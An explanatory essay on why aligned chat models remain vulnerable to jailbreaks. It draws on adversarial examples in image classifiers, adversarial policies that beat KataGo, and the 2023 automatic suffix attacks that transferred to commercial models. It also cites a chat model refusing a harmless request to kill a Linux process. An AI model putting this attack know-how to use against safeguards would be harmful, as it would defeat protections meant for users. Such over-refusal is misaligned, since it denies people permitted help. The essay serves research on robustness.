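# Why aligned language models are unpredictably vulnerable, and how far such vulnerabilities can be anticipated

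## Alignment training and the ways a model can be unpredictable

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it further to answer questions usefully and refuse requests that could lead to harm. This further training, called alignment training, works on most requests but fails on some, and nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will fail.

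The vulnerability of aligned models is an old problem by the field's standards, and it persists. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that attacks on these safeguards had become harder, but that users could still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Whether anyone could have predicted a given failure depends on exactly what they were trying to predict and on how the model learned to refuse requests.

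### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

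In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each position in the text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, and a large model has billions of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is called a base model.

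To produce a reply, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the program always takes the most likely token. At ordinary settings the same question can get different replies, so a model that refuses a request nine times may comply on the tenth. The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that a given query produces it in a single sampled reply.

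A base model only continues text. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with alignment training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Pretraining also doesn't favour refusals, except where the source text contains them.

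The recipe that turned base models into assistants comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers first wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on a set of about 13,000 prompts. For some 33,000 prompts the labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's own replies from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The scores have a definite meaning. The probability that a labeller prefers reply *a* to reply *b* should come out as

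$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model writes replies to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted from the version that had learned by imitation, which leaves much of that earlier model in place. They added the penalty because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert explains that when training pushes too hard on the score, it keeps climbing while the real quality of the replies peaks and then declines. Labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-weight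 model trained with the penalty to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

Models learn to refuse from the labellers' comparisons. If labellers rank a polite refusal above a competent answer whenever a request is dangerous, the reward model scores refusals higher for such requests, and reinforcement learning makes the opening words of a refusal more probable in response to them. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training, even for potentially harmful requests, and left the harder design decisions to later work, but safety soon became one of the method's popular uses. Learning to refuse shifts the probabilities of the model's next tokens, and the model has no separate part that checks requests against a list of forbidden subjects. Developers often add a safeguard classifier, a second model that blocks requests or replies it classifies as harmful, but this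 is usually a network trained in a similar way.

### Written rules and selected weights

A cash machine, unlike a language model, follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as refusing any withdrawal larger than the balance. Anyone who knows the programming language can read that rule and reason about every possible amount, including amounts no customer has ever typed. If the machine pays out wrongly, an engineer can look for the faulty line and change it. Large programs do surprise the people who wrote them, so the difference is partly one of degree, but the engineer still has code to read and usually a statement of what the program was supposed to do.

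The developer of a language model has very little of either. Training selects the weights for their results on examples, and Bengio and colleagues list the poorly understood inner workings of models among the basic difficulties of managing their risks. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on alignment, stresses underspecification, meaning that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but solve the problem in different ways and behave differently on inputs unlike those in the data. The paper likens AI developers to chemical engineers. Developers closely control the ingredients and conditions of training, and can even forecast the finished model's average error, without knowing its exact properties. On the paper's account, alignment training also works through the data, so it shapes the model's inner workings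 only indirectly.

Suppose every dangerous request in the training data contains an alarming word, and no harmless request does. The rules "refuse dangerous requests" and "refuse requests that contain an alarming word" would then give the same result on every training example, so the training score could not distinguish them. Which rule the model learns would depend on details that nobody chose.

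In 2023, a user asked an early chat model how to kill a Linux process, which means closing a running program. In the reply, which Lambert reproduces, the model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, since the developer's guidelines for the data and the standing instructions given to the deployed model also contributed. Still, this false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, suggests that the model learned a rule that relies too heavily on single words. Such a rule should also miss dangerous requests that lack the usual words.

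Even an engineer who could read all of a model's weights would lack a complete standard to check them against, because "harmful" has no exact meaning, unlike "larger than the balance" in the cash machine's rule. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their labellers to mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A toxic passage does damage in a customer chatbot but may be useful to someone building a filter for toxic passages. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether a reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Even on the simpler question of which of two replies was better, their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

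### Average case and worst case

With no rule to inspect, what remains is to observe the model's behaviour, and one can sum up that behaviour in two quite different ways. Write *q*(*x*) for the elicitation probability of a harmful reply to input *x*. Let *D* be a distribution over inputs, that is, a description of how often each input turns up. The average-case failure is the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from *D*:

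$$F_{\text{average}}=\sum_{x}D(x)\,q(x)$$

Worst-case failure ignores how common an input is. Take the set *A* of all allowed inputs, for example everything a user could type into the chat window, and ask whether any of them fails:

$$\text{is there an } x\in A \text{ with } q(x)>\varepsilon\,?$$

The small number ε sets how likely a harmful reply must be before it counts. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used a criterion of this form in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* for models that sample their replies. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) turns the same idea into a robustness score, equal to one minus the highest risk that any admissible attack achieves.

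Suppose that every message to a model carries a random six-digit reference number. The model refuses all dangerous requests except those carrying one particular number out of the million, with which it always complies. If every request is dangerous, the average-case failure rate is one in a million, but the worst-case failure rate is 100%, because the model always fails when a message carries that number, which is an allowed input. A tester who sends a thousand messages with random numbers has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a failure.

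Now suppose someone discovers the number and posts it on a forum, and soon one message in a hundred contains it. The average-case failure rate rises ten-thousandfold, to about 1%, even though the model's weights have not changed. The average failure rate therefore depends on the model's users as well as the model, and those users include people trying to break it. The worst case depends on the set *A*. When a developer lets a model accept images as well as text, *A* grows, and the worst case over the larger set is at least as bad as over the smaller one.

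Nobody can check every input in *A* for a real model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> inputs of just twenty tokens. Researchers therefore search for failures, and finding none is weaker evidence than it looks. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a paper on the statistics of robustness, separates two claims that test results tend to blur: that no failing input exists near a given input, and that a particular attack found none. It also points out that accuracy on test data estimates a probability, with known margins of error, whereas an average over attack results need not estimate any well-defined probability. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the problem in practice by showing that the automatic attacks of the day missed harmful inputs that brute force could find.

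Models can be trained directly against worst-case inputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this training as robust but overly conservative, and ordinary training, which minimises average error, as accurate but brittle. For a chat model, excessive caution would presumably mean many more refusals like the Linux one. The paper proposes a compromise in which a model is trained to withstand most perturbations of an input, with high probability, rather than all of them. This gives up the guarantee that no perturbation will succeed, which is the guarantee that matters against an attacker who searches for exceptions.

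### Jailbreaks and the search for them

An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a model fail. A jailbreak is an adversarial input, or a way of writing such inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Early jailbreaks needed no technical skill. Carlini and colleagues recall that users "social engineered" ChatGPT into harmful replies by inventing a respectable pretext.

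Most jailbreaks work for only one request, or only some of the time. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. It matters far more because anyone who has it can use it for new questions without searching again, and can share it with people who could never have found it.

Companies look for such weaknesses through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before others do. Red-teaming finds many weaknesses, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that its methods regularly fail to identify failures before deployment. The paper also cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on then-recent models already in production at seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

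How much a test shows about a defence depends on how hard the testers try and what they know. A defence that stops every jailbreak on last year's list may have learned to stop only those jailbreaks. In the terms used above, a fixed list of old attacks is one more distribution *D*, so success against it is an average-case result and only weak evidence that the defence is robust. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, comes closer to testing the worst case.

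### Three things one might predict

People who call a vulnerability "unpredictable" can mean any of three things. With the six-digit number, they may mean that we can't predict whether any number unlocks the model, how often messages will contain such a number, or which number it is.

The first is a prediction that a weakness exists. It can come from a mathematical argument or from experience with similar systems, and it doesn't require an example of the weakness. Its value depends on when it is made. Predicting that every aligned chat model would break was informative before anyone had broken one, but after 60,000 successful attacks, predicting the same of the next release adds little.

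Predicting how often a model will fail requires a definition of failure, a distribution of inputs, and some reason to think that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive after release. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world. A forecaster can get the failure rate right without understanding the cause, as an insurer does with house fires.

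The hardest thing to predict is the form of a failure, meaning which input or which change in training will trigger it. Changes in training matter because developers and customers keep adjusting models after alignment training, and an adjustment made for a harmless purpose may disrupt the model's refusals. Form is also what defenders most need to know, because they cannot block a particular route to failure without knowing what it is. Predicting the form correctly also means predicting that the failure exists, but a proof that some failing input must exist may not show where to find it or how often users will encounter it.

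A forecaster can therefore be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Each case below, from the image classifiers of 2013 to the model releases of 2026, raises three separate questions: whether anyone had reason to expect a weakness, whether anyone could have estimated its rate, and whether anyone could have identified the trigger before it was discovered.

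## Image classifiers and Go programs that fail on chosen inputs

An image classifier is a network that takes the pixels of a picture and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "car" or "ostrich". By 2013 the best classifiers did well on photographs outside their training data. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a classifier which recognises a photograph can fail to recognise a copy that looks the same. Researchers had commonly assumed that it would recognise any such copy, since changing every pixel by an invisible amount doesn't turn a car into an ostrich.

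They looked for failures by optimisation. Take an image *x* that the classifier *f* labels correctly, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and pick a wrong label *l*. Then look for the smallest change *r* that produces the wrong label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where *m* is the number of pixel values. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the researchers used an approximate method that relies on the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the classifier's error would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients too, but to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stayed fixed and the image changed.

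The search succeeded on every image the researchers tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals. The researchers called such images adversarial examples.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports its most careful measurements on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. One simple network misread only 1.64% of ordinary test digits, but changing the pixels by about 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits barely legible to people, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The damage therefore depended far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

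Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, which was surprising because a network's exact weak points might be expected to vary with its training. The researchers split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. They altered test digits until one network misclassified all of them, then enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of these digits, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%. An attacker could therefore prepare images on one network and use them against another that shared none of its training examples.

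Szegedy and colleagues did not claim to understand the cause. They suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals, so random sampling would almost never hit one.

They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could stretch the distance between two inputs. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would have guaranteed that no tiny change to an input could alter its label, but a large one doesn't show that such changes exist, because it is only an upper limit. Anyone with AlexNet's weights could have done this calculation before the discovery and learned that the limit did not rule out this weakness, but that would not have been enough to predict it.

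### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first widely accepted explanation. It argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. This explanation did not rely on isolated pockets of inputs where networks fail.

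Consider a linear model with 10,000 inputs, in which every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative. An attacker may shift each input by 0.01, up or down. If the attacker shifts an input up wherever its weight is positive and down wherever it is negative, every shift adds 0.001 to the output, and together they add 10. If a tester instead chooses up or down at random, about half the shifts cancel the other half. The average effect is zero and the typical effect, measured by the standard deviation, is 0.1. With *n* inputs, weights of size *m* and shifts of size ε:

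$$\Delta_{\text{chosen}}=n\,m\,\varepsilon=10,\qquad \Delta_{\text{random}}\approx\sqrt{n}\,m\,\varepsilon=0.1$$

If the output has to move by 5 before the label changes, the chosen shift is twice as large as it needs to be. A tester who tries a billion random shifts will almost certainly never see the output move by more than 0.7, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model is stable. The ratio of the chosen effect to the typical random effect is √*n*, so it grows with the number of inputs. It is close to 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 input values.

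Designers build deep networks largely from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if this near-linearity caused the vulnerability, an attacker could compute the gradient once and shift every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increased the error, without a long search. On MNIST, shifts of 0.25, which leave the digits readable to people, made one deep network misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, shifts of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

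The linear account also explained why different models make the same mistakes. Networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one network tends to fool another. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Errors also occurred over broad, continuous ranges along these directions, which counts against the idea that they lie in scattered pockets.

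Obvious remedies did little. Twelve separately trained networks with their outputs averaged still misread 91.1% of digits altered to fool the group. Adding random noise to the training images left error rates between 86% and 90%, as expected, because random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction. Adversarial training, which involves generating altered images throughout training and teaching the network their correct labels, helped more. It cut errors under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network remained confident when it was wrong.

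*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but the strict form of that explanation has not held up. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. On the strict reading, an image and its altered copy should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that they fall in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation. The arithmetic above arguably survives, because many small effects can add up even along a nonlinear path, as long as most of them push the output the same way. But the finding leaves open why a network should respond to those directions at all.

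### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to these directions because doing so helps them classify ordinary photographs. A feature, in their terms, is any number *f*(*x*) that one can compute from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

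$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting labels correctly. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as the ears do, the network will use the texture, even though people can't see it and an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change to the image.

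Their main experiment tested whether such patterns exist in real data:

1. Take each training image in CIFAR-10 and choose a new class for it.
2. Alter the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigns it to the new class.
3. Replace the correct label with the new one, so that a picture which plainly shows a dog now carries the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh network on these pictures, which to a person all look mislabelled.
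5. Test that network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the fresh network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of one classifier, the fresh network would have had nothing useful to learn and should have scored about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

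They then made the test harder by changing labels according to a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a "cat" and every cat a "ship". Because the visible shapes now consistently matched the wrong labels, a network that relied on them would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The fresh network scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule. It is hard to see how a network could score this well unless the invisible changes carried real information about the classes.

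The result also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools others, since any network trained on similar photographs is likely to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images, and the kinds that learned most from them were also the ones the original attack fooled most often.

Other researchers raised objections. Gabriel Goh found that a little ordinary visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled images, enough to account for a small part of the score. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use predictive patterns at all. A network cannot learn from them, and they don't transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist, so their account explains one source of the weakness, perhaps the main one, but not every source. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle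 of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, accepts that the patterns are real and useful, but it also recounts an experiment in which people guessed the machine's label for most of the adversarial images at rates well above chance. So people may not be wholly blind to what the classifier responds to. The cause remains in dispute, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests another candidate, that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

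The accounts lead to different expectations about later systems. On a strictly linear account, a less linear design might fix the problem. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, a more accurate network could be just as fragile, because the patterns that an attacker reverses are part of what makes it accurate. The network would meet the only standard applied in training, and the failure would appear only when someone compared its answers with human judgement. The imaginary filter that learns to refuse alarming words rather than dangerous requests fails in the same way.

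### Defences that failed against new attacks

By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences for image classifiers, usually with experiments showing that strong attacks failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker who knows the network's weights and how the defence works. The paper excluded defences that came with mathematical proofs.

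Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Some inserted a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed once was misleading the next time, or passed the image through so many successive computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, although images that fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues got around this, for instance by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation or by averaging over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

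The table compares the accuracy that several designers had reported under their own strongest attacks with the accuracy under the new ones.

| Defence | Images | Designers' figure | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each brightness becomes a row of on/off values) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
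| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a second network cleans the image) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The designers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Thermometer encoding was based directly on the linear explanation and was meant to make the network less linear. By itself it gave no measurable protection. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy under the same limit on pixel changes. Adversarial training, in the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, was one of the two defenses that worked as claimed. The other was cascade adversarial training, for which little had been claimed.

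The thermometer designers could hardly have foreseen the particular attacks, some of which did not yet exist. But Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of a spoiled gradient that anyone can check for. Full knowledge of a network should never make an attack weaker, because an attacker who has it can still do whatever an ignorant attacker can. Yet in the designers' own tests, accuracy was 80% under their direct attack and 67% under images prepared on a different network. They could therefore have seen from their own data that 80% was too high an estimate of accuracy under attack.

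Because of these failures, researchers now insist on adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues add that such an attack must come after the defence is complete, and that a designer who then changes the defence must attack the new version too.

Measured progress since then has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (April 2024), the best network correctly classified about 74% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after a standard set of attacks had altered them. The paper estimates average human accuracy on the same altered images at 90.46%. That estimate comes from a very small group of volunteers, who saw only the 2,629 images the network got wrong, and it assumes they would have got all the others right. It implies that they recognised about 64% of the images they saw. Every participant did markedly worse on the altered images than on the originals,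 so some attacks had made the images harder for people to recognise too, and a perfect score is probably the wrong target. The paper's extrapolation of network accuracy levels off at about the human figure. After a decade of work on images a few dozen pixels wide, the best network was still about 16 percentage points below that figure.

### A Go program that should have been hard to beat

Image classifiers still make ordinary mistakes, and their training includes no opponent, so a more capable system trained against an opponent might be robust. Go is a good test of this. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

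Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They knew it had weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, but self-play should have exposed the easy ones. An idealised form of self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo also checks its moves by searching through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines for each move, called visits, measures how hard it searches.

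The researchers looked for a weakness by training a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary first learned to set up positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

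The researchers then blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary used an entirely different method. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

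This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search made KataGo only slowly more resistant. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. The skill that makes KataGo superhuman in normal games evidently did not extend to this kind of position.

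People could use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played before. Human players later used the method against several more.

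### Three attempts to repair Go programs

Training KataGo against the cyclic attack did not remove the weakness, though a Go teacher can explain it to a beginner in a few minutes. From December 2022, after the weakness had become public, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

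Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this defence through another year in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Against the KataGo of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of the special training, a retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, trained with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, found a new weakness that didn't involve a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training. Against the version of May 2024, another cyclic adversary, whose attacks tended to involve a larger and longer ring, won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

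To test whether the developer had used too few examples, Tseng and colleagues trained a defender against the latest adversary, then an adversary against the new defender, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a fresh adversary outside these rounds, using under 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring.

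The defence still helped. The fresh adversary's win rate dropped to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original KataGo lost almost every game to its own adversary at that setting. The arms race made attacks harder to produce and narrower. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender, so a more efficient way to generate varied attacks might improve the defence further.

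The remaining attempt changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board starting from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program of professional strength around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against anything like it. The convolutional design was therefore not the cause. The researchers now suspect, but have not shown, that the cause is self-play, since a program that only plays its equal may never build the positions that would expose its error.

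### What the record implied for language models

Wang and colleagues published their first version in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. They argued that if a system as strong as KataGo was vulnerable, many others probably were too, though they acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually fragile. Even so, failures in both fields made the worry hard to dismiss. KataGo was superhuman, so a lack of skill could not explain its losses. Nor could changes too small to see, which are possible with pixels, because a point on a Go board is either empty or holds a stone. And unlike a classifier, KataGo had faced an opponent throughout its training. In both fields, training had selected the systems' weights for good results on typical inputs, which were photographs for classifiers and self-play games for KataGo. Developers select the weights of a chat model in much the same way, so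 by then it was reasonable to predict that any aligned chat model would fail on some inputs that an attacker could find.

It was harder to predict how often these failures would occur. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. A forecaster who counted past failures would have put the rate near zero, but the same network then lost 97% of its games to one opponent. For defences, the direction of the error was at least predictable. A designer was likely to overestimate a defence's robustness, often by a wide margin, until an independent attacker had tried to break the finished version.

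The form of the next failure was partly predictable in Go. After the first ring attack, a good guess was that the next successful attack would also involve a ring. Most did, but the gift attack did not. The guess was also too vague to protect KataGo, because small changes in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human player, got past each round of training. Training a new adversary revealed the next failure every time.

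That method does not carry over directly to text. An attacker can darken a pixel by one percent, but text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Following the gradient for a sentence generally leads to a point between the available tokens that corresponds to no text, so the single step that defeated image classifiers in 2014 only helps an attacker on a chat model guess which words to try.

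## The 2023 attacks on aligned chat models, and the paper that foresaw them

By June 2023 people had jailbroken ChatGPT many times by hand, but no program could reliably jailbreak an aligned model. Carlini and colleagues tried two leading automatic attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an openly available chat model whose training discouraged toxic replies. Each attack could set up to thirty tokens in the user's message, and it counted as a success if the reply contained a particular toxic word or phrase. ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time, and GBDA at most 1%. Against GPT-2, an older model with no alignment training, ARCA reached 84%.

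Alignment training might have made Vicuna robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find the inputs that would break it.

### Tests with a guaranteed solution

To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built problems that they already knew had a solution, and ran the attacks on those:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, for instance the word "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, and record which token GPT-2 predicts next each time. If there are too many possible sequences to try them all, use a million random ones.
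3. Pick the rarest result. After "Barack" the model nearly always continues with "Obama", but if the text in front has opened a bracket, it may close the bracket instead.
4. Ask the attack to find any text in front that produces this rare result.

The researchers chose outputs that appeared about once in a million sequences. They had already found each one by brute force, so a perfect attack would have solved every problem. The target tokens were harmless, but the task resembled an attack on a chat model because the attacker had to control a later token by choosing earlier ones. The researchers used GPT-2 because brute force takes too much computation on larger models.

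ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

These rates show how little a failed attack proved. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be robust or breakable. If it is robust, the attack always fails. If it is breakable, and ARCA does as well as it did on these problems, the attack still fails 88.9% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model is robust is

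$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.889}\approx 0.53$$

so the failure should raise the tester's confidence from 50% to only 53%. This calculation borrows a success rate from GPT-2, and nobody knew the true rate for aligned models. Carlini and colleagues expected it to be lower, since GPT-2 is easier to attack, and a lower rate would make a failure even less informative.

The researchers measured how weak the attacks were before anyone had a stronger one, whereas designers of image defences had usually learned that their tests were too weak when someone else broke the defence.

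### From images to a conjecture about text

More evidence came from chat models that accept pictures. These models turn a picture into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, like those they use to represent tokens. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to adjust the pixels, as with an image classifier. Carlini and colleagues attacked four small open models this way, and small changes to a random starting image produced the toxic text they wanted every time. Of the four, LLaVA needed only about a third as much change as Mini GPT-4, even though the two work in similar ways.

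They then conjectured that a better text attack might also make an aligned model produce harmful output. The image attacks had shown that some input vectors cause harmful replies, though perhaps no sequence of real tokens would have the same effect. The main reason to think none would was that text attacks kept failing, and the tests on GPT-2 had shown that such failures were weak evidence. This argument did not prove the conjecture. The measure of harm was also crude, since it counted any reply containing the toxic word, including one in which Vicuna swore and then explained that it was kidding.

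### Confirmation within weeks

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported a successful text attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for a string of tokens that, added to a harmful request, made the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing.

A universal jailbreak, a single string tuned on 25 harmful requests, got Vicuna to comply with 98% of 100 new ones. Another, tuned for Meta's aligned model Llama 2 Chat, succeeded on 84%. Most of the attack's components already existed. AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, also reached 98% on Vicuna when the researchers gave it the same goal, but only 35% on Llama 2.

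The tools had existed for three years, but nobody had used them this way. Zou and colleagues suggest that this was because earlier work concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where the altered text has to keep its meaning, so a string of gibberish would not have counted as a success. They add that models had only recently become capable enough for anyone to want to extract harmful text from them.

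The researchers had tuned their strings only on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models. They then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they could not inspect. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each one complied with.

| Model | Request alone | With one string | With any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
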